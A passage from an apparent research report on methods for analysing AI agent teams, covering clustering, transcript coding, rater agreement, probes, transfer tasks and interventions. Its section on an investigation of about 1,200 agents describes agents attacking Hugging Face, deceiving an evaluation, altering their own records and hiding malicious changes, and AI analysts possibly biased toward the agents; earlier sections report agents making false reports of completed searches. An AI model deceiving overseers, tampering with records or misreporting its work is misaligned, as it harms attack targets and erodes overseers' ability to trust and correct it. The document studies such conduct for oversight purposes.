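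This is a good way to make names testable, but the threshold also needs a baseline. In the patrol example, robots are at both gates on more than 99% of nights, so "guards both gates" would pass the 90% test for either cluster without distinguishing them. The analyst should compare the share of nights that fit the name inside the cluster with the share outside it.

The names matched the clusters much less well in Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cut 717 trajectories into about 24,000 pieces, sorted them into eight clusters, and looked for three behaviors that the original study had named: filling up with oxygen, the submarine bursting, and fighting at the surface. Only oxygen filling belonged clearly to one cluster. Bursting was more common in two clusters, and fighting at the surface showed no clear pattern. The researchers found no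 interpretable clusters in a third environment, a simulated running robot.

Some of this failure may come from the replication. The researchers had the original code for the grid game but had to write the Seaquest code from scratch. They probably used a different version of the game from the original study, which may also have combined the data in a more complex way. But if such details decide whether "fighting at the surface" is a cluster, the name reflects the particular analysis as much as the agent.

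Even in the grid game, one pattern depended on the amount of data. With 60 trajectories, all members of a cluster had the same length under two different clustering algorithms. With 250 trajectories, this pattern disappeared, though the three original cluster names still applied. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that the number of clusters stayed the same, so each cluster had to include more varied trajectories. Their main analysis of 60 trajectories had ten clusters, an average of six trajectories each. An analyst who stopped there could have reported that the agent has routes of fixed length and cited the agreement of two algorithms as support.

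## Reading the transcripts of language-model agent teams

Unlike simulated robots, teams of language models produce text. The agents write messages to each other, and before acting they usually write out reasoning that their teammates can't see. A *transcript* records all this for one agent, together with its actions and their results. It may contain explanations that an analyst would otherwise have to guess, such as "I'll take the south gate because nobody is there". But there is far more to read, and an agent's account of what it did, or why, can be false.

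### Who writes to whom

An analyst can learn a lot from messages without interpreting them. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model on a shared reward, without assigning roles. In one task, each agent receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any member submits the complete list in ascending order. Agents can write to one teammate or broadcast to all.

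Jha and colleagues used only the message log to sort every team into one of four classes. They then compared the classes' success rates among teams that attempted the same problem with the same version of the policy. The table gives the difference in success rate from teams that used direct messages, in percentage points. Training lasted 200 updates.

| Class | Success, updates 1–100 | Success, updates 101–200 | Share of teams, updates 101–200 |
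|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent never sends a message | −12.9 | −25.9 | 8% |
| Everyone sends, and some messages go to one teammate | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| Everyone only broadcasts, and some agents repeat themselves | +24.7 | +4.4 | 26% |
| Everyone broadcasts exactly once | +30.0 | +6.9 | 48% |

At the start of training, about half of the teams had a silent member. By the end, about 80% used one broadcast per agent. Two analysts who applied the classification rules to the same log would always get the same classes. The comparison holds the problem and the policy fixed, so the differences between classes can't arise just because later teams were better at everything. They may still have a cause other than the communication pattern, since an agent that misuses its tools may both stay silent and answer badly.

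The agents' prompt contained an example of a broadcast, so they didn't invent broadcasting entirely on their own. The example used the number forty-two, and when agents misstated their own number, they wrote "forty-two" in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for the next most common wrong number. The study also has only one training run per condition, so another run might produce a different arrangement.

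### What agents say about themselves

In the other task, each agent searches its own copy of the same maze of branching rooms for an exit. Agents can tell their teammates which branch they are about to search, or that a branch is empty. The simulator logs every move, so Jha and colleagues could check the agents' messages against their moves.

Agents that announced a branch entered it 98% of the time. Their reports that a branch was empty were always correct if the sender had visited every room in it. But some agents reported a branch as empty after seeing at most half of it, and the exit was there in 13% of those cases. In 65% of these false reports, the agent wrote that it had checked every door. Teams in which someone had read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

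These false reports are not necessarily lies. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the agents on demonstrations from a script that reported a branch only after accounting for every door. The trained agents kept the script's wording, so the claim about the doors may be little more than the usual way to end a report. An analyst who believed these messages would have wrongly recorded a careful search.

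Agents' reasoning can also leave out important information. In a variant of the number task, each agent earned reward only for its own answer, so sharing a number helped only its teammates, and many agents stopped sharing. Late in training, silent agents were right 5.6% of the time and agents that sent messages 1.8%, while having a silent member lowered the team's success by about six points. This looks like freeloading, so an analyst might expect the silent agents to have written something like "I'll wait for the others to share first".

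The silent agents mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their turns. In 47% of turns they planned to send their number, but many never did. When a teammate's notification interrupted an agent's first turn, the agent never sent a message in 54% of cases, compared with 16% for other agents. The interrupted agents read their messages and continued from there. The agents look disorganized from their reasoning but selfish from their rewards. Silence benefited the agent either way, so training did not discourage it.

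### How a codebook comes about

Most of what agents write can't be checked against a log, so analysts need a consistent way to interpret it. They can use a *codebook*, a list of defined categories to apply to passages of text. Social scientists have built codebooks for decades with grounded theory, a method that draws the categories from the material instead of from a hypothesis. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated the method with AutoTraceGT, a program in which language models carry out every step.

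Suppose the four patrol robots run on language models and talk by radio. The analyst starts with *open coding*, attaching a short label to each passage that seems to matter. "I'm coming up to the north gate to help" might get the label "joins teammate", and "Need a hand up there?" might get "offers help". AutoTraceGT writes labels of two to five words and stores each with the steps it refers to and a short quotation, so a person can check the label.

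The analyst then groups the labels into categories, a step called axial coding. Both labels above could go into "reinforcing the other gate". AutoTraceGT does this for batches of 30 transcripts and compares each batch's categories with the codebook so far. It merges a proposed category into an existing one whenever they match, and it can also add a new category, split an existing one, or flag a problem. In transcripts of an agent that repairs software, for example, the category "edit application errors" began with 9 supporting examples. Over ten versions of the codebook, AutoTraceGT merged ten proposed categories into it, such as "misapplied edits" and "syntax-breaking edits", and the category ended with 84 examples. When the codebook is finished, AutoTraceGT describes how the categories relate to one central category. These categories only describe behavior, unlike ExRole's groups of turns,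 which were used to train a team further.

The analyst stops at *saturation*, when new transcripts no longer produce new categories. AutoTraceGT stops after two consecutive batches in which fewer than 20% of its changes to the codebook add a category. The final codebook depends partly on how readily AutoTraceGT merges categories. When Lu and colleagues told it to treat adding and merging equally, it stopped under the same rule with 26 categories instead of 20.

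Saturation is also weak evidence that a sample includes rare behavior. With one of the models Lu and colleagues tried, AutoTraceGT finished after three to six batches, or 90 to 180 transcripts. If the owners of the patrol robots sampled 120 of their 1,000 nights, they would have a 36% chance of missing all 8 nights on which all four robots stayed at the north gate. Even if the sample included one of those nights, a coder that tends to merge categories might file it under "reinforcing the other gate", along with many harmless visits.

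### Whether two raters agree

If two people apply a codebook to the same passages and get different results, the definitions are too vague to support a count. But the percentage of passages they agree on is a misleading measure. Suppose two people each read 100 radio messages and mark those in which a robot says it is leaving its gate. Each marks 10, but they have only 5 in common. They agree on the 5 messages that both marked and the 85 that neither did, so their agreement is 90%.

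Most of that agreement comes from both raters saying "no" to nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater had marked as many messages as they actually did, but at random. In this example $p_e = 0.1\times0.1 + 0.9\times0.9 = 0.82$, so $\kappa = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44$. If each rater had marked 50 messages, 45 of them the same, the observed agreement would still be 90%, but $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

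An analyst looking for a rare strategy should compute kappa for that category alone. Kappa over the whole codebook can be high because the raters agree on the common categories, even if they disagree about half of the rare cases the owners care about. A high kappa also shows only that two people read the definitions in the same way, so they could agree perfectly on which robots sound confident without learning which ones are guarding the gates.

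### How much of a human codebook AutoTraceGT recovers

Lu and colleagues tested AutoTraceGT on transcripts of simulated household chores (ALFWorld), research questions (GAIA) and online shopping (WebShop). Human experts had already listed the types of failure in these transcripts and explained what went wrong in each one. A second language model judged which of the experts' categories matched a category in AutoTraceGT's codebook, and whether the codebook covered each explanation.

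| Tasks | Human categories | AutoTraceGT categories | Human categories recovered | Recovered in a single pass | Transcripts whose explanation the codebook covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| WebShop | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 63.6% | 87.9% |

In the single-pass comparison, the same model read as many transcripts as it could at once and wrote a codebook straight away. Working in batches recovered more categories on all three sets of tasks. The exact percentages need some caution because they can't be plain shares of the categories listed (75% of 15 is 11.25). In GAIA, the codebook recovered most of the categories but failed to cover the expert's explanation in about four of every ten transcripts.

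Because a language model did the matching, two graduate students judged 100 of the same pairs without seeing its decisions. They agreed with each other on 87 pairs. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa is 0.37/0.5 = 0.74. On those 87 pairs, the students found seven matches that the model had missed and rejected only one that it had accepted. The model was somewhat strict, so the true recovery rate may be a little higher.

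Seventeen of AutoTraceGT's categories had no human counterpart. The students reviewed them all and judged every one to be a real behavior, although three were not clearly failures. In one, an agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. An analyst who codes only what agents say would record this as a change of plan.

Lu and colleagues tested AutoTraceGT only on agents working alone and left teams to future work. The program codes one transcript at a time, which is a problem for teams. If robot 1 writes "cover south for me" and robot 3 goes south, neither transcript alone shows that one robot directed the other. A team version would probably have to link each message to the agents that read it before coding started.

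### Codebooks for failure and for everything else

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a handmade codebook for teams. Lu and colleagues report that it lists 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, derived by applying grounded theory to more than 150 transcripts. The list suits engineers who want to know why a team breaks down. It is less suited to the owners of the patrol robots, because a codebook of failures may have no category for an open gate on a quiet night.

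*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Act·ONOMY, a codebook meant to cover everything agents do, whether or not they succeed. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning, reasoning and evaluating, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. Six of the researchers built it from 565 descriptions of agent behavior in 20 published papers, so its categories cover only behaviors that earlier researchers thought worth describing.

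Two of the researchers tested the definitions on 20 new sentences. Kappa between them was 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the sub-actions. Between one of them and a language model, it was 0.74 and 0.71. Lower agreement on the sub-actions is normal because finer categories are harder to tell apart. These figures are rough, since with only 20 sentences a single extra disagreement lowers the raw agreement by five points and kappa by a little more. The sentences also came from research papers, which are tidier than transcripts.

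Gao and colleagues then had a language model apply Act·ONOMY to transcripts that Cemri's group had released, 100 from each of three systems. AG2 and HyperAgent are teams, while SWE-Agent works alone. HyperAgent and SWE-Agent both repair software, but HyperAgent used a larger share of its actions for reasoning (24.0% compared with 15.7%) and a smaller share for carrying things out (17.3% compared with 29.5%). The two systems faced different samples of problems, which may explain part of the difference. AG2 solved math puzzles and used the largest share of its actions for evaluating, but its transcripts include instructions to verify answers, so that share partly measures how well the agents follow instructions.

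Profiles like these describe a whole system, so they can't show who did what. To find roles, analysts could compute a profile for each team member and then measure specialization, using the codes as the list of activities. They would need the finer categories, because Act·ONOMY puts messages to teammates and the use of outside tools under the same broad action. At the top level, an agent that messages every teammate could look the same as one that only uses tools.

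The fine categories also pointed to a possible bad habit. In one transcript, SWE-Agent wrote that it ought to test its repair, noted that it couldn't, and submitted the repair anyway. Gao and colleagues looked for the same sequence in 32 other transcripts and found it in 4 of 16 failed attempts and 1 of 16 successful ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in six. It is reasonable to hypothesize that the habit contributes to failure, but problems that are hard to test may also just be harder to solve.

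### An investigation of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they tried to work out what this accidental team had done and why. They came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, and had six days at OpenAI's offices.

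OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the attack. To check whether these were enough, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, but the investigators traced only three of those to agents in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the fifteen to the set, so the first check had missed half of the matches. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 attack messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the attack activity.

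For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI collected 1,196 transcripts with a single search for any agent that had used the board during the period. Together with the earlier ones this made about 1,300. A new sample of 100 messages gave a much better result. The investigators' tools found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and attributed six more to an agent in the set. (The rows of the published table add up to 101, so one of the counts is slightly off.)

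Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, though by itself a sample with one failure in 100 supports only about 95%. They estimate that they could see less of the activity, a bit over 90%, because many transcripts have gaps or end early. The check started from messages on one board, so it can't reveal agents that only read the board, or messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, and the investigators know of some.

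The choice of transcripts also affects what a percentage means. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts come only from those that used the board. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. These agents had found the board and stayed, so the figure doesn't show how likely a typical agent was to join.

Even the number of messages depends on how it is counted. The raw record of the board has about 1.2 million entries, but most are fragments of files. After reassembling the files, the investigators counted a little over 70,000 messages and files. When they counted from the transcripts instead, they got about 110,000 messages. The higher count probably includes many messages that agents tried and failed to send.

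### How a coordinator became visible

One agent began assigning work to the others, though nobody had appointed a leader. It sent hundreds of assignments, which the investigators estimate were about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% at first and fell to about 5% as other coordinators became active. These estimates are uncertain because they combine two ways of recognizing an assignment.

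The coordinator had more reach than the 10% share suggests, because agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Counting only direct messages would miss this, so Wijk and colleagues also traced the work from one agent to the next. Of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, 9 (30%) belonged to agents that had at some point received an assignment originating with the coordinator, although a sample of this size is compatible with anything from about 15% to 50%.

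The tracing shows that work spread outward from this agent, but not whether the assignments made the group more effective. The investigators say it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Some agents may also have ignored their assignments.

The investigators nearly missed this role because they misread the coordinator's name, which appeared throughout the messages. Until their third visit, they thought it was the name of a project phase. This mistake is easy to make in a record full of abbreviations.

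### When AI agents do the reading

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so Wijk and colleagues couldn't read them all. They had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. In each of twelve sweeps over the full set, the model looked for one kind of behavior, such as an agent helping others at no benefit to itself. It explained every passage it found and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5.

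The answers depended heavily on how the investigators framed the question. One sweep found a particular kind of deceptive intent in at least 20% of agents, while earlier, looser criteria had produced estimates of around 50%. The agents had also altered some of their own records, and an early sweep for deception missed this. Such alterations weaken any claim that something never happened. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had no time to read much of the material on large joint projects and team structures.

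An AI analyst drew up a codebook with 56 subcategories to sort the messages by purpose, and another model applied it. The investigators then grouped the subcategories into broader categories. They found that the classifier was very unreliable at separating two of these, both about misleading the evaluation, so they merged the two in their charts. Lu and colleagues' program merges categories that mean the same thing, but the investigators merged these two, which had different meanings, because the classifier confused them. Merging them was the honest choice, but it means the charts can't show whether the agents moved from one approach to the other.

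Some errors by the AI analysts were simple. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to take the side of the agent they were reading about, which is harder to catch. In one case, an agent attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change, and the analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first account may have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. Both analysts leaned the same way, so the second didn't correct the first, and they might well have scored a high kappa despite their shared bias.

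The investigators could check some of the analysis against known times. Individual actions had no recorded times, so the analysts estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Wijk and colleagues hid about 139,000 of these known times one by one and compared each with its estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in groups, so this test overrepresents stretches where times are easy to estimate. OpenAI supplied 20 exact times as a further check. The investigators had no such record for checking judgments about motives and deception, so they relied on spot checks, often of passages that the AI analysts had picked out.

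Wijk and colleagues also had to consider whether the analysts were honest. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis, and had worked with other agents on things they knew were out of bounds. The researchers didn't notice any analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have caught it.

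## Testing skills with new tasks and internal read-outs

Recordings and transcripts show what a team did in the situations that came up, but they reveal less about what the agents could do in other situations. If robots 1 and 2 have guarded the north gate on every recorded night, the owners can't tell whether either robot could find the south gate. To test for an ability, researchers can give a trained agent a new task that requires it, or look inside the agent's network for the information the task would require.

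### How a transfer task works

A *transfer task* is a new task that tests a trained agent for a particular skill. The analyst keeps the trained network but resets its last layer, which turns internal features into actions, to random values. The analyst then fine-tunes the network (trains it further) on the new task and records how quickly the score rises and where it levels off.

A network without the skill might learn the task too, so the analyst compares these figures with those of another network trained on the same task from scratch. Suppose the owners of the patrol robots want to know whether guarding gates has taught a robot its way around the compound, so they train it to fetch objects from random places. It succeeds on 80% of tries after 1,000 practice runs, while a new robot needs 5,000 runs to do as well. The patrol training clearly helped, but perhaps only because the robot had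 learned to steer and avoid walls. A better comparison is a robot that has spent as long wandering around the compound without guarding anything. If the patrol robot also learns faster than that one, the guarding itself probably taught it something useful.

### The five hide-and-seek tests

Baker and colleagues tested their hide-and-seek agents in this way, comparing them with agents trained from scratch and with the agents that had earned reward only for reaching rarely seen situations (count-based exploration). They ran three seeds per method, and six for one test where results varied more.

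The tests used the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as hide-and-seek, but each involved a single agent. The researchers put zeros in the parts of its input that normally describe hiders. The tests therefore can't show whether the agents had learned teamwork.

| Test | What the agent must do | Hide-and-seek pretraining compared with the baselines | Change over the six phases |
|---|---|---|---|
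| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right, then report how many went left | Slightly worse than exploration | Best in phase 1, then lost |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both | Rises steadily, 20% better in phase 6 than in phase 1 |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both | Improves |
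| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both | Little relation |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, reached slightly later | Little relation |

Hide-and-seek pretraining came first on three of the five tests, which is weak evidence by itself, because it would do at least that well about one time in five if the three methods were equally good. Evidence of a real benefit has to come from the size of the gaps, which Baker and colleagues describe as not drastic.

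The researchers ran the same tests on a checkpoint from each of the six phases of training, and these results are more informative. Performance on lock and return rose steadily across the phases, which suggests that the agents' memory for places improved. That makes sense, because hiders have to fetch and lock more and more objects before the seekers can move.

In object counting, by contrast, agents from the running-and-chasing phase did much better than all the baselines, but later agents had lost this advantage. An analyst who tested only the final checkpoint would conclude that hide-and-seek teaches agents little about keeping track of hidden objects. The network's memory is limited, and later training may have filled it with information that mattered more for the reward, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

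### Shelter builders who gained nothing

Recordings of hide-and-seek show the hiders building shelters, but pretraining in the game gave no advantage on shelter construction. Agents from the first phase, who had not yet learned to use boxes, did about as well on the building tests as agents from later phases. A null result on a transfer task therefore doesn't show that a skill is missing.

The skill could have failed to transfer for several reasons. The test room has no interior walls to build against, and the agent has to enclose a stationary cylinder instead of hiding inside a shelter itself. The reward is also different, because 100 rays point at the cylinder from the edges of the room and the agent loses 0.001 per step for each ray that reaches it. Resetting the last layer may also matter, because it removes the link between what the network detects and what the agent does, so the agent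 has to relearn when to grab and lock. Agents trained from scratch reached the same final reward, so transfer may have had little to improve except the speed of learning.

Baker and colleagues blame the way the network stores skills. They believe the agents' skills are entangled with each other and with the circumstances of hide-and-seek, so fine-tuning can't easily separate out the useful part. On this view, the gains on the other tests came from reusing features, such as a good internal description of where the boxes are, rather than skills. This conjecture fits the results by phase, but a plain mismatch between the tasks would also explain the shelter result.

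The shelter test does respond to some differences in skill. The researchers also compared several versions of the exploring agents, and those that had learned to handle objects better outperformed the others on shelter construction, lock and return, and sequential lock. They learned construction from blueprint faster at first but were more likely to fail later, and they did worse on object counting.

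A positive transfer result shows how quickly a team can learn a strategy, not whether the team already uses it. Suppose the patrol team learns within 50 nights to send all four robots to whichever gate sounds an alarm, while a new team needs 500. The patrol team would probably have a similar advantage with any strategy that consists of walking to gates, including many it has never used.

### New tasks without retraining

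An analyst can avoid this problem by giving the agents a new task without any further training. Jaderberg and colleagues tested their capture-the-flag agents this way by removing the opponents, so that two copies of the same agent only had to fetch flags, on maps they had not seen. The main agent scored an average of 37 flags per match over 10,000 matches. Scripted players scored 14, and agents trained by self-play with hand-set rewards scored 9. Agents of the same design trained only on fetching scored 44, so the main agent reached about 84% of the score achieved with direct practice.

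Jaderberg and colleagues present this as a measure of how well the agents cooperate while navigating. It shows that the agents can fetch flags efficiently, but two good navigators who ignored each other would also score well. The evidence of cooperation would be stronger if the paper had also reported the score of one agent playing alone.

Baker and colleagues ran a similar test by giving the game more hiders, ramps or boxes than it had in training. The hiders' reward fell only gradually with four to six hiders or with three or four ramps, and it stayed stable with extra boxes. Some decline with more hiders is unavoidable, because all of them have to stay out of sight. In both experiments the agents had no further training before the new task, so their behavior came from what they had already learned. A failure would still be hard to interpret, since an agent may have the skill but not recognize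 when to use it.

### Reading facts from the internal state

Unlike the other four hide-and-seek tests, object counting didn't require the agent to learn anything new. Baker and colleagues kept its network fixed and trained only a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the number of boxes from the network's memory. If each box goes left or right with equal chance, always answering "three" is right 31% of the time, so the probe has to beat that. It also has to beat a probe on an untrained network, because even random connections can pass on some of what the agent has just seen.

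Jaderberg and colleagues used probes to find out what their agents' networks represented about the game. They wrote 40 yes/no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. This gives 200 facts. For each fact they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the fact is true from the network's internal state $h$, a list of numbers:

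$$P(\text{true}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Fitting chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Because a probe only adds up weighted numbers, it succeeds only if the network already represents the information in a simple form. The researchers fitted the probes on 4.5 million game situations and tested them on games they had held back.

They report the results as AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random situation where the fact is true than to a random one where it is false. Guessing gives 50%. For the fact "both flags are stray", meaning that both lie dropped away from their bases, the AUC was 91% for the main agent and 70% for an agent trained by self-play, so the probe could read this fact more accurately from the main agent's network. Both agents were trained, so judging what training added requires a comparison with the untrained network,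 which Jaderberg and colleagues also probed.

In probes of successive checkpoints, facts about the agent's own base appeared first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate. Some facts eventually had a neuron of their own, such as one that was active only when the teammate held the flag. Information about the teammate holding the flag was spread over many neurons after 45,000 games and was concentrated in that single neuron by about 200,000 games.

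The researchers counted a neuron as selective if one threshold on its activity classified more than 97% of 450,000 recorded steps correctly. Like raw agreement between two raters, this rule is too generous for rare facts. If a fact is true in only 2% of steps, always answering "no" is right 98% of the time.

### What the football players' networks emphasize

Liu and colleagues extended the method to their simulated football players and added a comparison. For 44 yes/no facts about the current state of play, they fitted one linear probe to the player's internal state and another to its raw observations over five time steps. They also fitted a small neural network to the internal state, to test whether a more flexible probe would find more. The figures below are balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on true cases and the accuracy on false cases), so guessing gives 0.5.

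| Fact | Raw observations, linear probe | Internal state, linear probe | Internal state, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is on the ground | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The player is the closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The teammate is within 2 m of the ball | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| The player is shooting | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| The player is dribbling | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
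| The teammate is intercepting the ball | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The raw observations contain the positions of the ball and the other players, so they largely determine who is closest to the ball. But finding the closest player requires comparing distances, which a linear probe does poorly. The network has already made this comparison, and the probe can easily read the result from its memory. A team needs this information if one player is to stay away while the other goes for the ball, so the result fits the division of labor in the recordings.

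The player's internal state was a worse predictor of whether a teammate had fallen than the raw observations were. Liu and colleagues suggest that a teammate's fall matters less to the player's behavior. The results for a teammate's interception were similar, but they varied by more than 0.1 between repetitions, so the difference between the two sources in that case could easily be noise.

They assigned individual time steps to the training and test sets at random, whereas Jaderberg and colleagues kept each game entirely in one set. Football time steps are 30 milliseconds apart, so many test cases have a near-identical neighbor in the training set. This may have raised the accuracies, especially for the small network, which can memorize more.

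Liu and colleagues also used the probes to predict facts about the future, and compared the probes' accuracy with the players' strength. Among five players from their best population, and among the top three players from each of four training methods, probes of the stronger players' networks predicted more accurately. They compare this to human athletes, whose skill goes along with the ability to anticipate play. Another possible explanation is that strong players keep the ball and stay on their feet, which makes the next few seconds easier for any probe to predict. Probing all the players' networks on the same set of recorded matches would help separate the two explanations.

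### When a network contains information it does not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can read, but the network's output may not depend on that information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example that also applies to the patrol robots. Let $Z$ be 0 if an intruder is at the north gate and 1 if the intruder is at the south gate, and suppose a robot's internal state contains $Z$ exactly. The network gives "go north" a score of 0 and "go south" a score of $Z-2$, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. The score for south is −2 or −1, so the robot always goes north, even though a probe on its internal state would locate the intruder correctly every time.

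Real networks can also contain information they don't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested, even in sequences unlike those used in training. But when the researchers deleted the part of the internal state that the probes relied on, the networks' behavior hardly changed. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in networks that solve Sudoku and mazes, deleting the readable features had a weak effect or about the same effect as deleting random ones.

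The error can also go in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the network's representations of the objects with those from another image changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from these representations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. An analyst using only probes would have picked the wrong layer as the one that affects the answer.

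In other cases the network does use the information that the probe reads. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences produced by a process with hidden states, and found that the best possible estimate of the hidden state could be read from the models' activations. Editing this information in any of three ways steered the models' predictions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the same approach for a network that predicts moves in a board game. Researchers change the activations until the probe reads a board that differs in one square, then check whether the predicted moves become the legal moves on the altered board.

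*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent closer to those in this report, one that learned a box-pushing puzzle from reward with no built-in planning procedure. The researchers used probes to decode the agent's intended route from its memory. They then added the probe's directions to that memory, and after four steps the probe decoded a different route. This kind of edit could change the probe's output without changing the agent's behavior, so the route the agent then takes is a better test.

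### Editing the internal state fairly

If editing a model's internal state has no effect, the edit may only have been too weak. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers could read a language model's answer from its internal state and tried to push the state toward a different answer. They had decided beforehand to interpret the results only if the method could change the answer at the point where the model gives it. It did so in none of 400 cases, so they declared the experiment uninterpretable. Without this check, they might have reported that the model doesn't use the information.

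An edit that changes a network's behavior still needs to be compared with controls, because damaging the network almost anywhere can change its behavior. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares each targeted edit with no edit, a random edit, and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

Teams are harder to test because one agent's changed action alters everything the others respond to afterwards, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Suppose the owners edit robot 3's memory so that a probe reads "robot 4 has gone north", and robot 3 heads south. If robot 4 sees this and goes north, both gates still have a guard, and the edit has changed what two robots do without changing the team's result. The owners would miss this if they looked only at robot 3's next action, so they have to run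 the whole night.

The choice of recordings affects probes even without any editing. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested whether agents trained by reward had learned to track the hidden state of their task. Probes fitted on the agents' own play found 106 gaps, where the agent's network failed to do this properly. With random play instead, 102 of the gaps remained and ten new ones appeared. The agents' own play had concentrated on a narrow set of situations, which made these ten networks look better than they were. Similarly, if a patrol team always splits two and two, a probe might seem to read an absent teammate's position when it has only learned the team's habit.

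### What agents can do and what they do

The football players' internal estimates only partly match their actions. Liu and colleagues placed a player deep in its own half with the ball and a teammate on one wing. By the end of training, the player's estimate of future goals was higher when the ball traveled toward the teammate's side. Yet the player scored only 0.6 for kicking that way, where kicks unrelated to the teammate's position would score 0.5. Accurate kicking may be hard for a body with 56 joints, or the estimate may have little influence on where the player kicks. An analyst who read only the estimate would overstate how much the team passes.

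Ability and behavior differ more for the two cooks in Mao and Perrault's kitchen game. They would score similarly on a test of ability, but a count of their actions would show one doing almost all the work. Both results are correct, and the team's owners would need the ability test to decide whether the idle cook could take over if its partner failed.

Proof that a team lacks an ability would be very valuable, because it would rule out any strategy that requires that ability. If the patrol robots couldn't detect an alarm at the other gate, the owners could stop worrying that an alarm there would draw all four of them away. But a failed probe may have been too simple or have looked in the wrong layer, and the shelter builders failed a transfer task that tested a skill plainly visible in the recordings. The owners would have stronger evidence if they checked the robots' sensors and radios and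 found that no signal from an alarm at one gate could reach robots at the other.

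## Changing the situation to test a claimed strategy

Suppose the patrol recordings include 40 nights on which an intruder appeared at the north gate. Each time, a robot from that gate set off after the intruder, and about a minute later robots 3 and 4 left the south gate and ran north. They may have been reacting to the intruder, whom they could see across the yard, or following the teammate they saw moving. Both explanations fit all 40 nights, and another 400 such nights wouldn't distinguish them, because the intruder and the moving teammate always appear together.

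If the robots follow a moving teammate, anyone who lures one robot away from its post may leave the other gate unguarded too. To find out whether the robots do this, the owners have to write down what each explanation predicts, change one thing, and compare the result with the predictions.

### Two interventions on the patrol robots

In one intervention, a staff member plays an intruder at the north gate while the owners hold robots 1 and 2 in place. In the other, nobody comes near the gate, and the owners steer robot 1 along the path it took on one of the 40 nights.

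| Why robots 3 and 4 leave the south gate | Intruder in the north, robots 1 and 2 held still | No intruder, robot 1 moves |
|---|---|---|
| They react to the intruder | Leave | Stay |
| They follow the teammate | Stay | Leave |
| Either is enough | Leave | Leave |
| They need both | Stay | Stay |

Each row has a different pattern, so the two interventions together can distinguish all four explanations, but neither can alone. If the owners staged only the intruder and saw the robots leave, they still wouldn't know whether a moving teammate has the same effect.

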